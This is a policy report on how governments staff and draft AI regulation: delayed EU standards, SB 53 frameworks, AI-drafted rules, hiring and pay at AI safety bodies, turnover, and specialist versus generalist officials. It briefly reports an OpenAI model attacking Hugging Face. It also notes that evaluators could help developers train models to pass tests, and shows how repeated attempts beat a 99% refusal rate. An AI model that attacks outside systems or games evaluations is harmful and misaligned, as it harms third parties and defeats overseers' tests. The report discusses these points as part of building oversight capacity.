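In October 2025 the standards bodies told JTC 21 to set up a small group of its existing experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target, but most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

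The following month, the Commission proposed postponing the duties until the standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest. The final law instead set fixed dates, delaying the duties by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and by 12 months to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Fixed dates let companies plan, but if the standards slip again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

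The delay therefore gave a private committee's timetable considerable influence over when a public law took effect. Companies on such a committee lose little if it works slowly, although there is no public evidence that any of them deliberately slowed the work. The European Commission could not easily check whom the experts worked for. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for their affiliations in August 2025, the responsible department replied that it held no documents showing them.

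### What if each company writes its own rules?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which leaves more of the technical content to companies than the EU does. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an emerging consensus around such laws in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI wants Congress to pass a national law that builds on them, includes yearly independent audits, and overrides state laws on the same risks.

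Suppose one company promises in its framework to withhold any model that completes a practice cyber-attack in at least two out of ten attempts. Another company promises only to consider extra safeguards. Both release models that succeed three times out of ten. The first company has broken the law, while the second has complied as long as it discussed extra safeguards. An official who understood the test would see that the second promise was weak, but SB 53 gives the state no power to demand a stronger one.

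This approach lets the rules keep up with the technology. A company can replace an outdated test in days, without waiting for new legislation, but it can also lower its standards in the same way. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days, so the main safeguard is public criticism.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU Code also write their own frameworks and set their own limits for acceptable risk. But the Code specifies what a framework must contain, and the Commission can judge the framework against the duties in the AI Act. A weak commitment can therefore be a breach in itself, though the AI Office needs someone who can recognise that it is weak.

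OpenAI has an obvious interest in a single national law based on documents it already knows how to write. But its support is weak evidence that such laws are ineffective, because it also wants Congress to require the government to test the most capable models before release, once the US testing centre has enough staff. The centre would recommend safeguards but could not block a release.

### Can AI draft the rules?

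In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter had told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted Gemini to produce a first version in no more than 20 minutes, and a draft to be ready for White House review within 30 days of the initial idea. According to meeting notes, he said the department wanted "good enough" and didn't need even a very good rule.

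In the demonstration, the presenter took a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which a US agency explains a planned regulation and sets out its wording. One employee recalled that the draft lacked the wording of the regulation, which is the part that would bind people. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of the explanatory part as "word salad", but courts rely on that explanation when they check whether an agency had good reasons for a rule.

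No measured results appear to be public. The department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, but the rule was still unpublished when ProPublica wrote about it. A fair trial would give the same instructions to Gemini and to experienced drafters, then have reviewers look for mistakes without knowing who wrote each draft. It would also count the hours staff spent on corrections, since a 20-minute draft saves no time if it takes a month to fix. AI models have improved since the demonstration, so one bad example is weak evidence of what they could do now.

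Faster drafting may also move the delay to a later stage. Bolton, Potter and Thrower found that the White House's regulatory reviewers take longer when they have too much work, and a large number of 30-day drafts would give them more. The Transportation Department also has fewer people to check the output, after a net loss of over 100 attorneys since January 2025. For AI rules, the drafting tool may even come from a company that the rule would regulate.

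### How much expertise does the client need?

People who study government contracting often argue that an agency needs its own experts even to be a competent client. The Commission's experience with standards offers some direct evidence. The Commission used to rely on outside consultants to assess draft standards, and it says drafts commonly had faults that led to rejection or further revision.

For the AI standards, the Commission has decided to do the assessment in-house. Seven officials, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit, attend JTC 21's meetings as observers. They explain the law to the committee but don't draft the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards, and the Commission concluded that it had the expertise it needed.

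That is the Commission's assessment of itself, written in response to a complaint. The earlier rejections may also have had other causes, such as stricter legal checks after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies closely. In-house expertise also did not get the standards finished, and eight months after the review, six drafts still needed emergency treatment. The Commission can refuse to endorse a standard that does not meet the law's requirements, but it cannot rewrite the technical content.

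The Code of Practice took just over nine months from the first meeting to the final text, while the standards will have taken more than three years. The Code's chairs could overrule participants, but JTC 21, which is writing the standards, needs consensus. So an agency that wants outsiders to work quickly should give someone the power to decide, however many experts it employs. The Code also shows that a small agency can commission a text it would have struggled to write alone.

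Expertise matters most when officials get most of their information about a rule from the people it will bind. If a developer claims that a proposed test would delay every release by six months, an official who has run similar tests can judge whether that is plausible, but one who hasn't must believe the claim or ask another company with the same interest. Lawyers are just as necessary. The Transportation Department employee noticed that Gemini had left out the regulation because they knew what a regulation should contain.

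The AI Office will need that knowledge again soon, because it expects to review the Code at least every two years. The outside experts who wrote the 2025 text have no obligation to come back, so the Office will depend on whichever of its own staff are still there.

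## Why are specialists hard to hire and keep?

An AI engineer who takes a government job usually earns less than half of what an AI company would pay, and may wait months for the offer. Some can't apply because they don't have the required citizenship. Those who join may find that promotion is slow and that a change of government could end their work.

### Pay

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the salary range in EU job adverts from 2025. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for a pro-Trump think tank, compares federal pay with company pay. The British figures come from UK AISI's job adverts, converted at $1.35 to the pound.

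| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, recent adverts in 2025 | $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed |
| UK AISI, technical programme manager | £85,000–135,000 (about $115,000–182,000) |
| UK AISI, top level in a technical advert | £145,000 (about $196,000) |
| US general pay scale, maximum in Washington, 2025 | $195,200 |
| The same, with the largest bonuses normally allowed | $250,600 |
| Median software engineer in the AI industry | Over $500,000 |

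The industry figure is approximate because it comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay. Packages also usually include shares, which may lose value. The most sought-after researchers earn far more. Transformer mentions packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which no public pay scale could match.

UK AISI's top pay is almost the same as the American maximum, so Britain hasn't attracted specialists simply by paying more than Washington. At the top level, AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230 to a civil service base salary of £68,770. According to AISI's *Careers*, staff can spend the allowance as they like, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base salary. A top-level engineer therefore gets about £20,000 a year towards a pension, instead of the £42,000 they would get if the contribution applied to the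 full package.

US agencies can pay bonuses, but a 25 percent bonus raises the top salary on the general scale to $244,000, close to the overall pay limit. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, can lift that limit for posts it considers critical. IFP expects CAISI to need salaries above the general scale for its senior researchers. NIST can offer these through special scientific posts.

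A national government could probably afford competitive salaries for AI specialists, although the Institute for Law & AI argues in a report on staffing for AI emergencies that keeping hundreds of them on such salaries would be prohibitively expensive. Paying 100 engineers $500,000 each instead of $195,200 would add about $30 million a year, which is three times what Congress gives the US testing centre but a tiny share of the federal budget. The pay ceilings are the harder obstacle, because they apply however much money an agency has.

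### Slow hiring, citizenship and clearance

EU recruitment takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from new technology, told Transformer that candidates take other jobs while they wait. Staff must also be EU citizens, and the Office is under pressure to balance all 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks the balance is an unwritten political wish. Seeking this balance shrinks an already small pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said Europe's AI experts often move to the United States for higher pay or choose hubs such as London and Paris over Brussels.

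Even the faster hiring routes in the American government routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Until 2028, agencies can fill technical AI posts without the usual ranking of applicants, but Salvador and colleagues think attracting suitable candidates is a bigger problem than choosing among them. Hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI specialist, so an agency without specialists may not recognise a good one.

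Some of the work also requires security clearance, for instance when testers need classified information about weapons. In the US, many of these clearances are open only to citizens. Secret clearance typically takes several months, and top secret clearance with access to intelligence material can take six months to over a year. Rules on past drug use disqualify some applicants and discourage others.

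British security clearance depends heavily on how long someone has lived in the UK. The level called Security Clearance usually requires at least two years, and Developed Vetting, which covers the most sensitive work, usually requires at least ten. A researcher who moved from California to London in 2026 could start testing models immediately but might have to wait until 2036 for Developed Vetting. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at UK AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that such rules can prevent experts from sharing their knowledge in classified settings.

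### How UK AISI recruited faster

British civil servants normally get their jobs through "fair and open competition", in which the department advertises a post and compares the applicants. In 2024 UK AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, for a quicker way to hire. The people AISI wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

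The law allows the Commission to exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The two bodies used this power to pilot "Class Approvals", which work roughly like this:

1. The department shows that the work is urgent and that it can't find the skills elsewhere in government.
2. The Commission approves a small number of appointments to a certain type of role.
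3. UK AISI chooses the people itself, after several technical and behavioural interviews.
4. UK AISI reports on its hiring, and the Commission checks that it has kept to the conditions.
5. If the checks go well, the Commission allows more appointments.

The Commission considers the pilot a success and has extended the approach to other organisations. But it hasn't published how many people UK AISI hired this way or how much time the approvals saved. The exemptions are also meant to bring in skills for a fixed period, so people hired faster this way may have less job security.

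UK AISI can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. But lawyers and policy staff have to meet the usual civil service nationality rules, and the talent allowance appears only in adverts for technical posts.

Money also helped UK AISI. It began with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures Transformer cites. UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, compared it to "great startups within government". It also offers staff time for their own research and chances to publish, which an office busy enforcing a law would probably struggle to match.

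Some people also joined AISI for its mission. Geoffrey Irving had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he described coordination on AI as important and under-resourced.

UK AISI changed so many things at once that it is unclear which mattered most. But its pay was no higher than the US government's maximum, so its success suggests that quick hiring, open nationality rules and attractive work can make up for much of a salary shortfall.

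### Who leaves, and why?

UK AISI doesn't appear to publish a turnover rate, so the evidence comes from individual departures. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced Oliver Ilott as head on an interim basis, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The institute's careers page now lists both Irving and Yarin Gal, a research director, as former staff.

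Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco area for family reasons. He also planned to start a non-profit to research how to align AI with human aims. He called UK AISI his favourite job to date and said he would keep advising it. Wallich went to the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit.

Governments also recruit from each other. Friederike Grosse-Holz left UK AISI for the EU AI Office's safety unit, and at least two people moved the other way in 2025. None of the institute's leavers with a known destination joined an AI company, but these are a handful of people with public profiles and may not be typical of its engineers.

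In 2026 AISI advertised for someone to lead its work on pay and reward, at a salary of £44,620. The advert described pay and retention as "top priorities" for AISI's director and chief technology officer. The person hired would work on the technical allowance and on unusual pay proposals for senior staff.

Wallich mentions rigid promotion structures as another source of frustration besides pay. In a civil service with fixed grades, an engineer who wants a large raise often has to wait for a vacancy or become a manager. In a US survey that Salvador and colleagues cite, only 47 percent of federal employees thought their workplace meaningfully recognised differences in performance.

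Political backing can also disappear quickly. In 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, UK AISI's parent department. Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, as expecting the reorganisation to take 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models". By late November the institute's position looked stronger. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that Burnham cited the institute's advice on growing AI risks and offered its expertise to other countries.

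American technologists have had more reason to worry about their jobs. The federal government has lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles since President Trump returned to office, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. His administration also closed 18F, a unit that helped agencies build software. The US testing centre has lost directors to dismissal and resignation.

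### What job security and discretion do

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) offers a theory of why some officials become experts and stay in government. In the model, some officials care about policy and others don't. Each official decides whether to work to become an expert, and the legislature decides how much discretion officials get. The expertise is useful only inside government, so no other employer will pay for it. Officials who acquire it do so for the chance to improve policy.

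In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an official needs 8 units of effort to become an expert, and getting the rules right is worth 6 units a year to her for the next three years. A company would pay her the equivalent of 3 more units a year.

| Conditions | Net benefit of three years as an expert, before the effort | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Secure job, full discretion | 3 × (6 − 3) = 9 | Becomes an expert and stays, since 9 is more than 8 |
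| Secure job, discretion over 40% of decisions | 3 × (2.4 − 3) = −1.8 | Leaves |
| The same, but the government matches company pay | 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 | Stays without becoming an expert |
| Full discretion and matched pay, but a 50% chance of dismissal before each year | 0.875 × 6 = 5.25 | Stays while she can, without becoming an expert |

In the last row, 0.875 is the number of years she can expect to stay in the job (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125). Matching company pay keeps her there but doesn't make learning worth the effort. An official with no interest in policy won't make that effort under any of these conditions, and will take whichever job pays better. A government that removes security or discretion therefore loses the experts who would have accepted lower pay, and raising salaries afterwards mostly attracts people motivated by money.

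Officials who care about policy have views of their own. If legislators give them discretion so that experts make the decisions, they have to accept some decisions they would not have made themselves. Legislators may reasonably refuse to give that discretion to an agency whose views are very different from theirs.

The theory fits AI only partly, because testing frontier models makes an engineer more valuable to companies. UK AISI's staff would probably keep learning even if ministers ignored them, and then leave for a better offer. The theory applies better to skills that companies reward less, such as turning a test result into a legal demand that courts will uphold.

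Irving's account still supports the idea that influence helps keep specialists. He valued seeing research feed into policy, and within days of arriving he was advising on the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, voluntary safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He also wrote that the institute had gained more freedom over time by producing good results.

### What does turnover cost?

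The Institute for Government, a British think tank, estimated in *Moving On* (2019) that excessive turnover cost the UK civil service between £36 million and £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. Some departments were losing 20 to 25 percent of their staff a year, although many of those people moved to other government jobs. The estimate doesn't include the harm to policy, which is the main concern for AI rules.

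Better evidence on quality comes from Brazil. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Towns that changed party replaced many more municipal staff, including school staff. Pupils' test scores in those schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th.

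In the same towns, schools that the municipality didn't run showed no such fall, so a general local problem is unlikely to explain it. But a new mayor may change more than the staff, and the researchers can't completely separate the effects of those changes. An AI agency could suffer more than a school, because it may depend on one person who knows how a particular test works, while a town can usually find another qualified teacher. But it could also suffer less, because AI specialists who leave for better jobs usually give notice and can hand over their work, which sacked officials may have no chance to do.

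Turnover does more damage when hiring is slow. Suppose an office has 40 specialist posts, people stay for two years, and replacements take six months to arrive. Each post is then empty for a fifth of the time, so eight are vacant on average. If newcomers need another six months to learn the job, only 24 posts have a fully effective specialist. Cutting the hiring time to a week would raise that number to about 30, almost as many as the 31 the office would have if it instead doubled the time people stay to four years.

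### Which remedies help?

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Special pay | Part of the gap with companies | Slow hiring, rigid promotion and political insecurity |
| Tours of duty | The need to give up an industry career | Loss of knowledge each time a tour ends |
| US Tech Force | The need for each agency to run its own search | Slow onboarding, and a shortage of senior specialists |
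| Secondments | Low pay, if the home employer pays the difference | Limits on who can come and what they can do |
| Emergency reserve | Slow hiring and clearance in a crisis | The everyday work of writing and enforcing rules |

Kratsios, the President's science adviser, favours fixed-term tours of duty for CAISI. He told the July hearing that model testers could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports. A fixed end date makes lower pay easier to accept and lets an agency advertise for a successor in advance. But an engineer who takes six months to learn the job will spend a quarter of a two-year tour learning it.

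The Tech Force is the largest current American scheme of this kind. OPM launched it in December 2025 to place about 1,000 early-career technologists in federal agencies for two years. Salvador and colleagues report more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. OPM then vetted candidates centrally and gave agencies shared lists to choose from. The lists held just over 700 names by the spring, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*.

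Getting recruits started took longer. In May, agencies had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started work (FedScoop, *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*). By November, about 500 had started, half the original goal (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*). Officials had complained of lengthy onboarding and of veterans' preference, which gives former service members a legal advantage in federal hiring.

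The scheme shows that many technologists will at least consider government work. It is weaker evidence about hiring for frontier AI, because many of the jobs involve modernising agencies' own software, and OPM hasn't published how many recruits test advanced models. Recruits can try to stay on after two years. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a November bill that would make this easier.

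Secondments can get around the pay ceiling. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or non-profit can lend an agency a specialist for up to two years, extendable by two more, and keep paying the specialist's salary. But the law excludes for-profit companies, where most of the relevant expertise is. An agency can instead appoint a company's employee as a temporary expert or consultant, but that person can't do work that the agency's regular staff already do, so a department would struggle to use this route to add an engineer to its drafting team.

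The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national reserve of specialists who would get clearance in advance and train together, so the government could call them up quickly. Salvador and colleagues suggest a similar reserve whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year, starting with a $100 million programme at the Pentagon. Either reserve could help after a major cyber-attack, but writing and defending a regulation takes months of continuous work.

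Companies might also refuse to release people in a crisis, when they most need their own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI's staff would have known the model best, but any serving as reservists would have been investigating their employer.

### Moving between government and AI companies

People hired from AI companies know things that officials can't learn from published research, such as how a training run is organised and which safeguards staff find easy to bypass. That knowledge goes out of date quickly, so a government has to keep hiring even if nobody leaves.

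Specialists hired from AI companies may also bring those companies' assumptions. When Irving left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he cared about was better done inside AI companies. He later called this "a bad take" and blamed it partly on groupthink, because companies concentrate on a fairly narrow set of approaches. An agency that hired only from two or three companies might design tests with the same blind spots.

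Financial ties are a more direct problem. The Tech Force plans to borrow managers from its partner companies, which numbered 37 by June 2026 and include OpenAI, Meta and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. These managers take unpaid leave and may keep shares they have earned but not yet received, an arrangement the Justice Department's legal office approved. If a manager is due $1 million in shares, a decision that raises the company's value by 5 percent is worth $50,000 to them.

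Making people sell their shares would remove that incentive, but Salvador and colleagues say the prospect of having to sell already discourages AI experts from joining the government. An agency could instead keep an engineer on loan from an AI company away from decisions about that company. The engineer would then work on decisions about its competitors, and might see their unreleased models and security weaknesses before returning to the company.

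Conflicts of interest also arise when officials take jobs at AI companies. Matt Clifford, the architect of Britain's AI strategy, had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, since 2022. He took a job at Anthropic in 2026 and at first kept the chair. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that he resigned as chair in September after Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, raised a conflict of interest. Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026) reports that the safeguards meant to let him hold both roles lasted five days.

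An official who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to write a damaging report about it while still in government. Evaluators who leave also know which tests the government uses and could help a developer train a model to pass them.

A waiting period before such moves would reduce both risks but make recruitment harder. An engineer with a $500,000 offer would lose more by waiting a year than they would earn in two years at the top of the general pay scale. Governments could pay people during the wait, as banks often do for departing staff. If 20 people a year left on the top general-scale salary, paying each of them for a year would cost about $4 million. That is a large sum for the US testing centre at its current size, but not for the expanded one that IFP and Obernolte want.

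## Should officials be generalists or specialists?

Even a government that pays its engineers well will leave much of the work on an AI rule to officials who came from another policy field and expect to move to a different one later. People in British government have argued for more than half a century about whether moving officials between fields is a strength.

The case for generalists is strongest when a rule has to satisfy people who want different things. Suppose a ministry wants developers to test a model again after each significant update. An official who has worked on tax, health and trade will know how to get that requirement past other ministries and through a legislature, and will ask what it costs a small company. She may also remember that regulators of medical devices faced the same problem with software that keeps changing. Since 2022, US law has let the regulator approve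 a device maker's plan for future changes, so the company doesn't have to apply again for each change. An engineer who has only tested language models might spend months working out a similar arrangement.

Specialists can tell how a rule would work in practice, and companies find it harder to mislead them. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with a cyber-attack. A generalist might think that rate sounds strict and write it into a rule, but a specialist would ask what happens when someone keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

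### The Fulton Report's attack on the all-rounder

Britain's permanent civil service dates from the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854, which proposed replacing patronage with competitive exams. Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service as Cabinet Secretary, credits that report in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (2026) with establishing the generalist, because it put first appointments on a uniform footing. According to the Fulton Committee's *The Civil Service* (1968), however, Northcote and Trevelyan saw possible advantages in candidates who had studied relevant subjects such as political economy. Macaulay's parallel report on India praised young men from Oxford and Cambridge whose studies had nothing to do with their future careers, and his view prevailed over time.

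The Fulton Committee, which Harold Wilson's government appointed in 1966, called the cult of the generalist "obsolete at all levels and in all parts of the Service". It found that the British civil service still saw the ideal administrator as a "gifted layman" who could take a practical view of a problem on any subject. Key officials rarely stayed in one job for more than two or three years, and often moved to a very different area.

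In its report's second chapter, *The Tasks of the Modern Civil Service*, the committee conceded that frequent moves taught officials how to operate the government machine and serve ministers. But it found that many gave advice on subjects they didn't understand well enough, and struggled to build useful contacts with experts inside or outside government. The lack of contacts matters for AI because an official who doesn't know the field may not know which experts to ask.

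Specialists such as scientists and engineers often worked in a separate hierarchy, while a parallel group of generalists handled policy and money. The service employed only 309 accountants and gave them no responsibility for financial control.

The committee wanted administrators to specialise by subject, at least early in their careers, in either economic and financial work or social policy. It didn't want engineers to replace them. It rejected the idea of keeping people within a group of related departments, because a single department contains very different jobs. An official at the education department might move from finance to school buildings to science policy. An official in a technology ministry today could likewise spend ten years moving from broadband to space to AI without learning any of them well.

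The Fulton Committee also saw a risk in using specialists as administrators. An economist who spent every day on briefings and negotiations could not stay a first-rate economist. An AI engineer in the same position would probably fall behind faster, because the field changes so quickly.

### What changed, and what later reviews found

The prime minister reminded the House of Commons that the government had immediately accepted three major recommendations, according to Hansard (1968), the official record of Parliament. These were to create a Civil Service Department, set up a training college and abolish the rigid classes that divided the service. The government later agreed that a panel including scientists and other specialists should help advise on top appointments (Hansard). One peer thought most of the recommendations were right but the tone of the report was wrong (Hansard).

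The civil service's institutions proved easier to change than its officials' careers. The government merged the administrative, executive and clerical classes in 1971, but it never divided administrators by subject, as the committee had proposed. It also declined to favour graduates with relevant degrees. Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the Civil Service Department in 1981, and the college's successor closed in 2012.

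A member of the consultancy team that worked for the committee later wrote in the New Statesman that senior officials had changed jobs every two years on the theory that knowing too much would cloud their judgement, and that specialists were meant to be "on tap, but not on top". The writer was hardly neutral, but the complaint has lasted. In *Matt Hancock*, Brecknell (2016) reports that the minister then in charge of the civil service announced that the days of the gifted amateur were over. Three years later, the Institute for Government's *Moving on* still found a culture that valued generalists who moved quickly above people who built up expertise. Two policy teams, on welfare at the Treasury and on homelessness at the housing ministry, had replaced almost all their staff in three years.

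The best-known figure from that review was wrong at first. The Institute for Government wrote that senior civil servants stay in post for less than two years on average, then corrected this to say that they *had been* in post for less than two years on average. If every posting lasts four years and start dates are evenly spread, the people in post on any given day will have been there for two years on average. If people are instead equally likely to leave in any month, however long they have been there, the same two-year average means that completed postings also average two years. The corrected figure could therefore describe typical postings of anywhere from two to four years.

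### What a longer posting is worth

Whether officials stay in a post for two years or four matters a great deal if the subject takes long to learn. Suppose an official needs nine months to learn enough about frontier AI to do the job properly. She would be fully competent for half of an 18-month posting, but for 39 months, or 81 percent, of a 48-month posting.

A good AI rule usually requires a lawyer and an engineer at the same time, which makes short postings more of a problem. The last column below assumes that their postings are the same length and start on unrelated dates, and that replacements arrive immediately.

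| Length of posting | Share of time at full competence | Chance that both are fully competent on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 50% | 25% |
| 24 months | 63% | 39% |
| 48 months | 81% | 66% |

These figures are calculated as if a learner were useless, which is too harsh. If competence instead rises steadily from zero over the nine months, it averages 75 percent on the short posting and 91 percent on the long one, which halves the gap. But a learner can still make mistakes that do lasting damage, such as agreeing to the wrong definition in a negotiation.

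Getting a law from proposal to enforcement also takes longer than one posting. The EU took more than five years, from the Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 to enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. With 18-month postings, four people in succession would have held each job during that time.

### Why officials move anyway

An official who knows all this may still leave, because moving is how she gets a pay rise. Before 2010, most British civil servants got an automatic pay rise each year. The Institute for Government's *The government is right to want to reduce civil service turnover* explains that ministers ended this to save money. The old system rewarded people whether or not they did well, but ending it left many officials with no way to earn more in the same job beyond the general pay award.

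Suppose an official earns £50,000 and can get 8 percent more by moving to a similar post every 18 months. Leaving general pay awards aside, this is how four years might look:

| | Stays in one post | Moves twice |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay over four years | £200,000 | £214,320 |
| Salary at the end | £50,000 | £58,320 |
| Months at full competence | 39 | 21 |

The government pays the official who changes posts £14,320 more than the one who stays, and gets 18 fewer months of competent work from her. It would have done better to give her the same pay rises for staying.

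Promotion prospects also push officials towards generalist roles. At the launch of his 2019 review, Tom Sasse said that specialists can soon hit a "career ceiling", according to the FDA, the union for senior civil servants.

The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that turnover fell from 12.7 percent in 2023/24 to 8.9 percent in 2024/25, mostly because fewer people moved between departments. It warns that this doesn't necessarily mean the problem is solved, since recruitment freezes may have left people with no jobs to move to. The government also doesn't publish data on moves within a department, so the figures don't include an official who goes from broadband to AI policy in the same ministry. The Fulton Committee complained about that kind of move in the education department.

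Romeo has promised changes. She wants to reward valuable expertise and reduce how often officials move to comparable posts for higher pay, according to UA.News' *Antonia Romeo announces changes to UK civil service performance assessment*, which cites the Guardian. She is also leading a review of how the civil service is organised, which is due to report in early 2027, according to Civil Service World's *Cab sec review of civil service set to report findings* (2026). In July, the civil service announced that it would replace its hiring framework with one that emphasises skills and expertise. *Civil service recruitment* (Markson, 2026) adds that leaders were considering a new mid-career entry point. Ministers and officials have made similar promises since 1968, so the pay rules will be better evidence of change than speeches.

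### How Brussels and Washington do it

Other governments give their officials different reasons to stay or go.

| System | Usual way in | Ways to earn more in the same job | What a specialist runs into |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK civil service | Application for a particular post, or a graduate scheme | Few, apart from general pay awards | A ceiling, unless they manage people or change field |
| European Commission, permanent officials | Competitions, many of them open to graduates in any subject | Regular pay steps, and promotion in grade without a change of post | Entry tests that may have nothing to do with their field |
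| European Commission, temporary and contract staff | Selection for a particular skill | Pay steps during the contract | In many cases, a limit of about six years |
| US federal government | Application for a post in a classified occupation | Ten pay steps within each grade | A pay cap at the top of the scale |

In Britain an official's grade is tied to the post, so promotion normally means winning a new job. A permanent official in the Commission holds a personal grade and can rise through several grades while working on the same law, which removes one reason to leave it. But few AI engineers will enter through a general competition, and many of the AI Office's technical staff are on fixed-term contracts. The Commission's system therefore makes it easy for lawyers and policy officials to stay, but may force out the engineers who know the models best.

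The American system favors specialists the most. Each federal job belongs to an occupation, such as computer scientist or attorney, with its own qualifications, and a person can spend a whole career in one. Someone who performs acceptably moves from the first pay step of a grade to the tenth in 18 years, which raises their pay by about 30 percent. But the list of occupations can lag behind technology. The federal government had no separate occupation for data scientists until 2021.

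Congress created the Senior Executive Service in 1978 as a group of senior managers who would move between agencies, but most of its members stay in one. Political appointees do much of the generalist's work of balancing competing aims, and they leave with the president. A new administration may inherit engineers who understand the models but nobody with experience getting a draft rule through the White House.

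### Do specialists do better?

The Indian Administrative Service (IAS), an elite body of officials who run much of India's government, offers unusually good data on specialisation. Ferguson and Hasan (2013), in *Specialization and Career Dynamics*, followed IAS officers' careers from 1974 to 2008. Eule (2013) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that there were more than 4,000 officers and that they did not choose their own postings. In most jobs, by contrast, ambitious people may choose to specialise, which makes it hard to tell whether specialising helped them.

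Officers with more specialised histories won more promotions at every stage. Early on, these promotions were often to jobs outside their specialism, so Ferguson and Hasan concluded that specialisation signalled general ability. Eule quotes Ferguson's explanation that with someone who has moved around a lot, "you can't tell if they're good at everything or bad at everything". Later, officers won posts that matched their experience, which suggests that the government was rewarding their skills.

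Promotion measures what superiors valued, so it doesn't show whether specialised officers did better work. Postings also weren't random. The economists Iyer and Mani found that Indian politicians control officials by transferring them between more and less important posts, and that highly skilled officers were moved this way less often. Able officers may therefore have had more settled careers, which would make specialisation look more useful than it was. A specialised IAS officer is also someone who has held several posts in a field such as finance or agriculture, which is closer to the Fulton Committee's specialised administrator than to an AI engineer.

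Carnegie Endowment (2016) reports that older officers who had joined in larger cohorts, and so faced more competition for top jobs, were less effective at improving economic outcomes. An engineer who expects no further promotion might likewise stay but work less hard.

### Does rotation prevent capture?

The best argument for rotating officials is that long relationships with companies can corrupt them, or just make them sympathetic. A corrupt bargain depends on trust, because neither side can enforce it in court, and an official who is about to move has little to offer in return. With an AI company, the bargain is more likely to involve hopes of a job than cash. Rotation is less effective against assumptions that the whole industry shares, because officials will encounter them at the next company too.

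Rotation might also make reports more honest. Suppose an evaluator cleared a company's model last year and now notices a weakness she should have caught. If she expects to test that company's models for years, she can play the weakness down and hope nobody else looks. But if a colleague is taking over in three months, he may well find it, and keeping quiet about it would look worse than having missed it.

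An AI testing body could get these benefits without losing expertise by rotating evaluators between companies while keeping them on the same subject. If evaluators changed companies every two years and needed one month to learn each new developer's systems, they would spend 4 percent of their time learning them. If they instead moved to a new subject every two years and needed nine months to learn it, they would spend 38 percent. With five developers to test, an evaluator could rotate between companies for ten years without returning to the same one.

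Fixed dates for reassignment also matter, because a minister who can move an evaluator at any time can remove one whose findings are inconvenient. Iyer and Mani describe a similar use of reassignment in India.

### Technical grades, paired drafters and short courses

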